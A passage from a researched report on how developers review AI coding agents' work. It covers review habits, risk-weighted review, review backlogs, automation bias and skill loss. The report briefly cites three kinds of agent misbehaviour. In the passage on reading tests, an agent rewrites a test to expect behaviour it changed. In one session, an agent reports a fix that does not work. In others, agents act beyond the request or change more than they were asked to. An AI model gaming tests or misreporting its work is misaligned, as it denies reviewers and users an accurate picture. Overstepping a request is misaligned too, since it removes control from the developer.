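Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the issues were old and a project's standards can change, and because the original reviewers could discuss a repair with its author, while METR's reviewers saw only the finished version. The METR reviewers' more detailed ratings show much less disagreement than their verdicts. On average, they rated the human repairs as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the repairs at 80% or higher. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a nearly finished repair was good enough.

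The maintainers also accepted human repairs far more often than AI-written ones, though they did not know which were which. Purely individual preferences would not produce that difference, but a shared dislike of the style of AI-written code could, if reviewers recognise that style and dislike it for reasons unrelated to how hard the code will be to maintain.

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 of FrontierCode, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because closer review kept finding cases that the original had overlooked. Maintainers evidently accept work that falls short of the standard they would set with 40 hours to think about it, so a merge decision reflects how much time the reviewer had as well as the quality of the code.

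Experts outside software disagree in a similar way. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared proposals for research on AI safety. They discussed their disagreements, and the final set of 92 pairs kept only judgements made with strong confidence. Even so, human researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, that figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Choosing research proposals is a different skill from reviewing code, but the human figure shows that experts can share some of their taste and still often disagree.

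In code, the two components are easier to separate. The objection to Claude Opus 4.8's warnings is a prediction that anybody can check by redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` and looking at the output. A rule that function names start with a verb is a preference, since a project could just as well choose nouns, but it is still worth enforcing because developers find things faster when all the names follow one pattern. It is still unclear how often maintainers' predictions are right. A direct test would be to give similar developers either the accepted or the rejected version of the same code, ask them all to make the same later change, and compare how long they took. Neither METR nor Cognition did this.

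### Why taste is hard to train

Companies improve coding models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever scored well. Tests suit this method because they take seconds and give the same result every time. METR's *Research Update* (2025) cites documentation quality as an example of something that is hard to test automatically, and warns that models trained on automatic scores may become better at tasks with such scores than at other work.

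The shop's second email function starts to waste people's time six months later, long after the training attempt that produced it. By then, dozens of other changes have touched the same code, and it is hard to work out which change caused the lost time. A company can ask maintainers for an opinion straight away, but they can only predict how much time will be lost, and their predictions differ.

The METR figures show roughly how much that disagreement matters. If maintainers accept a good repair 68% of the time and a worse one 34% of the time, and each repair gets one independent verdict, they will accept the good one and reject the worse one 45% of the time (0.68 × 0.66). They will do the reverse 11% of the time. In the remaining 44% of cases, both repairs get the same verdict, so the verdicts give the model no information about which was better. More reviewers would reduce the noise, but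 each verdict takes an expert's time. Rubrics such as FrontierCode's can turn some of that expertise into an automatic score.

In METR's November 2026 report on model capabilities, Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models on tasks with checkable answers doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

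The report also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. It is unclear from the verdict of "not useful" how close any design came to being useful, and neither task involves reviewing code. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

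Kinniment and colleagues report that models are nevertheless improving on these tasks too, but their results don't show why. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may carry over to judgement, or companies may have found better ways to train judgement directly.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests why progress on a task can seem impossible and then begin. It compares how successive models handled one programming experiment with 14 requirements. The early attempts were all so far from correct that a grader could hardly have ranked them, so training would have had no better attempts to reinforce. Once models produced partly working programs, the same requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. The essay suggests that some tasks that now look too hard to grade may be at the same early stage.

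If maintainers would accept only 3% of a model's changes, two attempts at the same task get different verdicts about 6% of the time. If they would accept half, the verdicts differ half the time, so comparing two attempts is far more likely to teach the model something. Maintainers' verdicts should therefore become more useful for training as models improve. A model trained this way would learn to predict what maintainers accept, even when they misjudge the problems code will cause later.

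## How developers review an assistant's changes

Many developers who use agents every day begin their review before any code exists. They agree on a plan with the agent, correct its mistakes as it works, and then check the result against what they asked for. By contrast, METR's maintainers judged finished code, and nobody could correct the models while they worked.

Three studies describe these habits. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. To "vibe", or vibe code, is to trust an agent's code without reading it carefully. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action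 Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. All three studies record what developers do, or say they do. None compares the mistakes missed by developers who follow a habit with those missed by developers who don't, so the studies can't show that a habit works. The evidence that a habit works, where there is any, comes mainly from experiments on the agents.

### Before the agent writes code

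A careful request states both the goal and what must stay the same. Huang and colleagues observed a developer who wanted to let users score annotations from 1 to 4. In the prompt, the developer described how the feature should behave, named the data types and functions to change, told the agent to ignore one panel of the screen, and reminded it that pressing "save" must still store everything. The developer listed three steps and asked the agent to do only the first.

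Some developers also set limits that apply to every task. One of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept a list of things the agent may never delete, and another called the project's instruction file the "most important asset". Others had never changed the default settings.

The next step is to make a plan. Of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues studied, eleven controlled the design of what they were building, and the other two were only debugging. Eight of the eleven wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written. Developers find more misunderstandings in a plan if they also ask the agent to list its assumptions.

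Experiments such as *SWE-Clar* support filling gaps early, but an agent's list of assumptions may be incomplete because it can only include those the agent has identified. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good code. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent then did, which saves time but means they miss any departure from the plan.

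Developers cut the work into small pieces. Two of the plans that Huang and colleagues saw ran to about 70 steps, but the developers using them never had the agent carry out more than six at once. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Small pieces leave the agent fewer decisions to guess at and give the reviewer shorter diffs. But the benefit depends on somebody checking each piece, and nobody did that in the BOBA-Bench chains.

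Many people skip this preparation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task in advance and instead refined their requests as they went. Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and these enthusiasts may be more methodical than most developers.

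### While the agent works

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). About a third had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

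*SWE-chat* (2026) includes a case in which a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project to new readers. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot because the agent's actions would make sense if its explanation were true. Böckeler recognised one in her Docker build only because she had seen the real fault many times. A developer without that experience can still ask what evidence supports the agent's explanation. In *Read Less, Steer More*, Edward Yang advises programmers to make the model justify anything that doesn't make sense and to treat it as "a really fast typist". He argues that people find code easier to read when they have directed how it was written. He suggests that beginners spend some time approving every edit individually to learn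 what models tend to do.

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched an agent live. They gave it small, quick tasks and looked at the result, occasionally glancing at the log. They took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble. These findings may differ from the survey's partly because of wording, since someone who occasionally glances at the log could truthfully say that they watch and intervene.

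Once an agent has gone wrong, correcting it in the same conversation does not always help. One interviewee found that the agent didn't recover even when given the right context, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This may be because the mistaken explanation stays in the context window after a correction. This is only one developer's experience, and agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments did repair some of their mistakes within the original conversation.

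Developers need to check an agent's commands when they approve them, because the diff they read later doesn't show which commands ran. Of the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets this way, though they may just be more cautious in general.

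### After the agent finishes

The reviewer's first job is to match each edit in the diff to a part of the request. An edit that matches none may be a side effect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% compared the agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected diffs. How closely developers read the code depends on how well they know the field. Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers, nine of whom were working within their own expertise and reviewed every change. Three were working in unfamiliar areas and did not necessarily read the code, but they ran the program, followed the agent's decisions and refused some of the packages it tried to install. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project.

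Tests are worth reading before the code they check. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) warns that an agent may change how a program behaves and then rewrite a test to expect the new behaviour, as the agent at Tricentis did. He advises reading changed tests more carefully than the code and, drawing on experience, reading them first if the diff rewrites many of them. New tests are also worth reading early because they show how the agent interpreted the request. Osmani also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code to see whether any test fails.

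The reviewer then uses the impact analysis described earlier to look for effects outside the diff, and runs the changed code. In another *SWE-chat* session, an agent reported a successful fix, but the user tried the feature, found it still broken and sent back a screenshot. Running the code has better experimental support than most of the other steps, because the agents in BOBA-Bench repaired many silent misses once they learned from an outside check that something was wrong.

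When the reviewer is a colleague, the developer submitting the change should finish some of this work before the review begins. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were willing to review one if it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. Osmani refuses to review a change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test output and proof that somebody ran it.

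Finally, the reviewer accepts the change, asks for corrections or throws it away. In *When I reject AI code even if it works*, Brasil (2026) says he rejects code if he can't explain the approach in his own words, or if he notices that he trusts the output more than his own understanding. He also rejects a diff that is bigger than the problem, an abstraction that nobody has yet shown to be necessary, and a change that works on his machine but makes the system harder to reason about. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, has a similar rule against committing code that he couldn't explain to somebody else. He has since admitted that he no longer reviews every line, even for production code.

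Brasil says he rejects everything the agent has written more often than not and starts over. He believes the second attempt goes better because he understands the problem by then. Restarting is practical because the agent can rewrite in minutes what might have taken a person days. However, the developer has to discard the faulty code as well as the conversation, since a new conversation alone did not help Cuadron and Gupta's agents.

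These rules are based on one programmer's experience, and following them won't catch every second-order error. For example, the shop's developer could easily explain a function that removes a customer's row, and the diff was no bigger than the problem.

### The sequence applied to the shop

Suppose the shop's developer starts again, this time asking for the deletion button and the confirmation email together and specifying that customers must still pay for what they have used. The developer also asks for a plan and a list of assumptions, and has the agent build the button before the email. The table shows where each flaw could be found.

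| Flaw | Step that can expose it | What the developer notices |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete" might mean hiding the account | List of assumptions | The agent intends to erase the row |
| A second function for sending email | Plan | The agent proposes a new function although `notify` exists |
| An unrequested redesign of the account page | Watching the agent | It starts editing the page's layout |
| Renamed variables in unrelated files | Comparing the diff with the request | The new names serve no part of the request |
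| No test of a customer who owes money | Reading the tests | Every invented customer has a zero balance |
| The billing job skips deleted customers | Tracing consequences | A search for the customer table finds the job |
| No final invoice | Running the result | A test customer with unpaid use gets no bill |
| The marketing report counts customers wrongly | None | The spreadsheet is on somebody's laptop |

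The missing test, the billing job and the missing invoice could each reveal the same mistake, but the developer's chances of noticing it at each step aren't independent. A developer who doesn't think of unpaid use when reading the tests probably won't think of it an hour later when choosing which test customer to delete. If the developer had a 50% chance of noticing the mistake at each of three steps, it would escape 12.5% of the time if the steps were independent, but 50% of the time if missing it at one step meant missing it at all of them. Searching for the customer table is valuable because it finds the billing job whether or not the developer is thinking about money.

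The sentence about payment in the request might prevent the error on its own, but a developer who thinks to include it has already recognised part of the risk.

### Deciding where to look hardest

Nobody can put every change through the whole sequence with equal care. In *I still care about the code* (2025), Böckeler treats working with AI as constant risk assessment, weighing the impact of an error, its probability and her chance of catching it. She judges impact by how critical the software is to the business and whether an error would get her called in the middle of the night. Probability depends on how difficult the problem is, how good the AI setup is and whether the model has the right context. Her chance of catching an error depends on the review and the other safeguards. She also suggests that developers imagine being on call for the application and ask when they would be comfortable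 releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

Böckeler gives no formula, but the factors combine naturally. Let p be the probability of a serious error, L the hours it would cost if it reached customers, and d the chance that something other than the planned review, such as a test or an alarm, catches it first. Without a review, the expected loss is

p × L × (1 − d)

The table applies this to three changes at the shop, with invented numbers.

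| Change | p | L | d | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on the account page | 30% | 0.5 hours | 90% | 1 minute |
| New version of the login software | 15% | 80 hours | 95% | 36 minutes |
| Account deletion | 10% | 60 hours | 20% | 4 hours 48 minutes |

Account deletion needs the closest review, even though it is the least likely of the three changes to contain an error and a failed login would do more harm. A broken login sets off alarms within minutes, but a missing invoice doesn't trigger any. If an hour of careful review would catch half of the remaining errors, it would save 2.4 hours on the deletion but only 18 minutes on the login software. The hour would be better used on something other than the login software.

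The ranking is only as accurate as the estimates, and developers can easily overestimate detectability (d). A developer who sees three passing tests might put d at 95% for the deletion too. Its expected loss then falls to 18 minutes, and the deletion ranks below the login software even though it is the most dangerous change. In BOBA-Bench, passing tests that the agent had written itself were very weak evidence of correct work, so they should raise d very little.

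File type is a poor guide to a change's risk. Osmani, who also recommends matching review effort to risk, says that a configuration change should get an automatic check and a glance. That is enough for most configuration changes, but configuration was among the triggers of the worst outages that paddo listed.

A reviewer also has to decide which parts of a change to read most closely. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) calls this problem trust calibration. A person reviewing a colleague's work knows roughly where that colleague is strong and can ask about anything odd. A model writes easy and difficult code in the same assured style, so a cautious reviewer has to read every line, which takes too long on a large diff. JetBrains sells programming tools, so it would benefit if the solution were a better tool.

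*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the framework, involved workshops with seventeen practitioners, seven of whom returned to sketch a review tool with three levels. The first level gives the reviewer an overview, such as a diagram of the parts that changed or a guided explanation. At the second level, the tool marks risky files and lines, treating code that has seldom changed as riskier to touch, and another model adds warnings. The third and most detailed level divides the diff into the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests, and links each set to the part of the prompt it serves.

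Heander and colleagues showed a video of a prototype to 43 practitioners, about a third of whom had attended the workshops. Of the 43, 63% expected it to make reviewing less work and 72% said they would use it. Nobody reviewed real code with it, so we don't know whether it helps people find more errors. It can also miss second-order errors, because it rates the risk of the lines that changed, and the shop's billing job was not among them.

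### What reviewers comment on

Even before agents, code review mostly served purposes other than finding serious faults. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) classified 570 review comments at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers surveyed, 44% said finding defects was their main motive for review, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a forgotten special case. Suggested improvements, such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts, made up 29% of the comments. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code around the team.

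The main difficulty in review was understanding the change. Most programmers said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. This is survey opinion, but it fits Naur's view that the important knowledge is in the programmers' heads.

For *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) collected a much larger sample of 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub projects. A language model sorted 19,007 of the comments into 12 themes.

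| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and correct behaviour | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundancy | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or rejecting edits | 10% |
| Tests | just over 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security and reliability | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |
| Performance | about 1% |
| Automated workflows | 0.6% |
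| Command-line tools | under 1% |

The top theme is much broader than Bacchelli and Bird's "defects", so comparing the two studies doesn't show that agents make more errors than people. The labels are also approximate, since the model's theme matched a human annotator's for 79% of a sample of 571 comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that the study has no human-written pull requests for comparison.

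The themes differed somewhat between the 2,035 pull requests that projects merged and the 483 they closed without merging. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of the unmerged pull requests and 3.1% of the merged ones, while documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of the unmerged and 12.5% of the merged. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers take the time to polish documentation when they already consider the code sound. But a project may close a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality, and with so many comparisons, some differences could be due to chance.

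None of the 12 themes covers effects elsewhere in the system. A reviewer's comment about the shop's lost invoices might have been filed under logic or tests, so the count can't show how often reviewers catch second-order errors. The count also covers only pull requests that drew comments. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests.

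*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. Their comments also covered a wider range of topics than those of AI reviewers, including questions about what the code does and explanations that passed on knowledge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises another comparison with human-written code, which found that people mostly stepped in on agents' pull requests to give guidance, for example by explaining the project's conventions and context.

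Counts of comments leave out the problems that reviewers missed. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, the engineering manager Cate Huston (2026) looked for those too. She had AI agents collect 4,176 comments and summaries by twelve of the strongest reviewers on a team she knew, and turn the recurring complaints into 57 checks. The agents then applied the checks to about 500 pull requests merged over six weeks, using the version of each that its first reviewer saw. They found about 700 problems, and reviewers had not mentioned 71% of them.

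| Type of problem | Raised by people or review bots | Raised by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as faults in concurrency | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Faults that an automatic check could find | 10% | 5% |

People were therefore best at catching the problems that needed judgement, though without the bots they still missed more than half of them. The true share they caught may be lower, because Huston derived the checks from the reviewers' own comments and the agents could see the review history. A problem that nobody on the team ever raised would not be counted. People and AI both wrote the team's code, so the figures don't describe agent-written changes specifically.

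Reviewers were also inconsistent. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. Huston read the examples and had the impression that the missed problem was often in a side change rather than the main one. That is a reason to go through a diff edit by edit, since reviewers naturally focus on the requested feature.

Huston then checked whether the misses had done any damage. Of 345 unflagged problems that the agents could trace, 20 were followed by a fix or reversal of the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for similar code. Most of the misses apparently caused no bug that anyone repaired during the follow-up period, but she had only two to 42 days of later history for each pull request and counted only repairs to the same lines. If the shop's developer fixed the lost invoices by changing the billing job, this method would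 count the deletion function as harmless.

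## Where human review falls short

Agents can produce changes faster than people can carefully review them. Suppose a team submits 20 changes a week and can review 25. If agents double the submissions to 40 and the team reviews no faster, the backlog grows by 15 changes a week. After ten weeks, 150 changes are waiting, which would take the team six weeks to review even if nobody submitted anything new.

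Delays grow well before submissions exceed capacity, because changes arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, let m be the number of changes the team can review in a week and a the number that arrive. As long as a is below m, the average number of weeks from submission to the end of review is

1 / (m − a)

If a team can review 25 changes a week and receives 20, the wait is one working day. If it receives 24, the wait is a full week, so a 20% rise in submissions makes the wait five times as long. Once submissions exceed 25 a week, the team has to find more reviewers, read less carefully or let some changes through unread.

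### Review under pressure at two companies

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that rise to agents. If both averages describe the same changes, each developer's output in lines roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

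In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3. The paper's main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, with the rest of the increase reflecting company-wide trends.

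The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Pull requests with | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

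The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading of good code, so the records don't show how many of these reviews were superficial. But the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the volume tripled, so about nine times as many went through without one.

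Reviewers did not give AI-written code less attention than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they spent about 20% longer in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024 on pull requests of every kind. A large volume of AI-written code may therefore also reduce scrutiny of the code that people write.

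### What a revert rate can show

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because those changes caused trouble. If reviewers had begun letting through many changes that crashed the product, developers would probably have reverted more of them. The flat rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

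The revert rate is much weaker evidence about second-order errors. To revert a change, somebody has to notice the damage, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than writing a repair. If the shop's developer repairs the billing job and leaves the deletion button alone, the revert rate stays at zero.

The number of faults can also grow unnoticed when the rate stays constant. If a company reverts 2% of 1,000 changes a month, it has 20 failures to deal with. If it makes 3,100 changes a month and reverts the same share, it has 62 failures, with no more customers or support staff than before.

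He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But they estimated that, at the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

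At Meta, changes that went through an automatic review system were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system accepts only changes it rates as fairly safe, so these lower rates don't show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues add in a footnote that experts examined the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". They probably mean that a person would have missed those faults too, although the wording is ambiguous.

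### Who reviews agents' work on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that had one, 59% had comments only from AI reviewers, 31% from both AI and people, and 10% from people alone. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

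These figures make agents' work look more neglected than it is, because projects differ in how much they review overall. Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests from agents and people within the same projects.

| Within the same projects | Submitted by agents | Submitted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Share of reviewed ones with only human reviewers | 8.1% | 25.2% |
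| Share of reviewed ones with only AI reviewers | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Share of all with any visible human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these projects, agents' pull requests got a review slightly more often than people's, and human involvement was almost equal. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Much of the 61% therefore comes from projects where review is rare or unrecorded.

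When a person had written the code under review, 94% of human comments were direct review, a category that includes short remarks such as "looks good to me". When an agent had written it, 66% were direct review and another 26% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code closely, or may just be passing on an error message.

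Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if it has no comments, even if someone approved it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment. Some of the 61% counted as unreviewed may therefore have had a human reader. But pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers may have had none, so the share that no person read could be anything up to about 84%.

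### Why reviewers miss mistakes they look at

Reviewers miss faults even in code they have read, so more time would not solve the whole problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Hurried colleagues often leave confusing names or half-finished comments, which prompt experienced reviewers to slow down. Agents tend to produce tidy names and fluent explanations even when the logic is wrong, so reviewers don't get those warning signs.

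People also tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises research by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. The habit is easy to acquire with a capable agent. If 19 of every 20 changes are correct, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. The faulty change may not cause a visible problem for months, so the reviewer rarely learns of the mistake.

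Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code has a limited effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it carried the label, or 15 extra seconds on 25 lines. Many said they had also read it more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this. Closer reading normally involves shorter jumps of the gaze, and the jumps were about as long on labelled code as on unlabelled code.

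The experiment did not measure how many of the planted faults people found. The extra time they spent on code labelled as AI's may have helped, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. It also counts against the idea that developers accept anything labelled as AI's work without checking it. Trust in AI varied. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people and reported paying the labelled code little attention, though the eye tracker recorded more time on it. Participants with less trust in AI concentrated on checking the logic of its code.

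Advice from an AI reviewer can also draw human reviewers' attention to less important problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Understanding code that somebody else wrote

A reviewer has to work out what the person who wrote the code already knows, such as why a condition is there and which cases it covers. Developers who write their own code gain that knowledge as they write. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how much of it they lose when they generate the code instead. The 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short piece of code by hand and produced another by chatting with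 a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both, for example by reversing a condition or changing a number by one, and asked the participants to find them.

On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves and took 20% less time. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The code consisted of single functions that participants had finished shortly before, and the model was small and ran on the researchers' own computers, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real projects.

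An agent that edits the files itself leaves the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half the experiment used an agent that wrote the code, and the other half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they could review every edit. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

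Novices who used an AI coding agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood it less well. A team lead who sees only the finished code could no longer tell which students would be able to repair it.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Although 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code. In answer to another question, 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

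The answers about wider effects are worse. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change affected the architecture and how far any damage could spread. Reviewers need that context to catch second-order errors. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and gains if companies think their reviewers are struggling. The survey also doesn't show how many respondents would have reported similar gaps before agents existed.

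### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Anthropic argues that people will still need the skill to catch errors and guide AI's output in high-stakes work. Developers have traditionally learned much of that skill by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, work that agents now do for them.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial conducted through an Anthropic research programme. The trial recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most had coded for at least seven years. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write full solutions on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

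In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who used AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, a gap the study reports as 17%, and did not finish significantly faster. The largest difference was on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors and solved them independently. This probably taught them how the library fails, which a reviewer also needs to know.

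However, some people in the AI group learned a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted these participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
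| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own way of working. People who like to understand things may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes, so telling a habitual delegator to ask questions might raise their score by less than 26 points.

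Nobody appears to have repeated the trial exactly, and related studies disagree. Balepur and colleagues found a result in the same direction with a more autonomous tool. Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller experiments. In one, 15 people using GitHub Copilot worked better on an existing project without understanding it any better, though those who checked its output often understood more. In the other, with 21 people, understanding was much the same with and without AI.

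All these studies last hours at most and measure what people fail to learn. They don't show that experienced reviewers lose existing skills, which would take years of observation to establish. The more immediate risk is to the supply of new reviewers, because a developer who has always handed faults to an agent will lack the experience that Böckeler drew on with her Docker build.

### Depierre's argument

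In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) argues that checking a coding assistant's work uses up the time the assistant saves. He is responding to supporters who often compare assistants to interns, because interns also make mistakes but a senior developer can check their work. He argues that the quick reviews common in the industry are good for spreading knowledge and enforcing surface rules, but that code from such an unreliable source needs something closer to a full inspection.

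Research on people reviewing other people's code, he says, sets two limits on an inspection of this kind. Reviewers find little more after an hour, and few reviews at more than 400 lines an hour are effective. He guesses that an average developer can manage two such sessions a day, which gives

2 × 400 = 800 lines a day

including tests, configuration and routine code. An agent that writes 5,000 lines in an afternoon has then produced more than six days' reviewing. Depierre adds that there is tentative evidence that people reviewing AI-written code find fewer defects while feeling more confident that they found them all.

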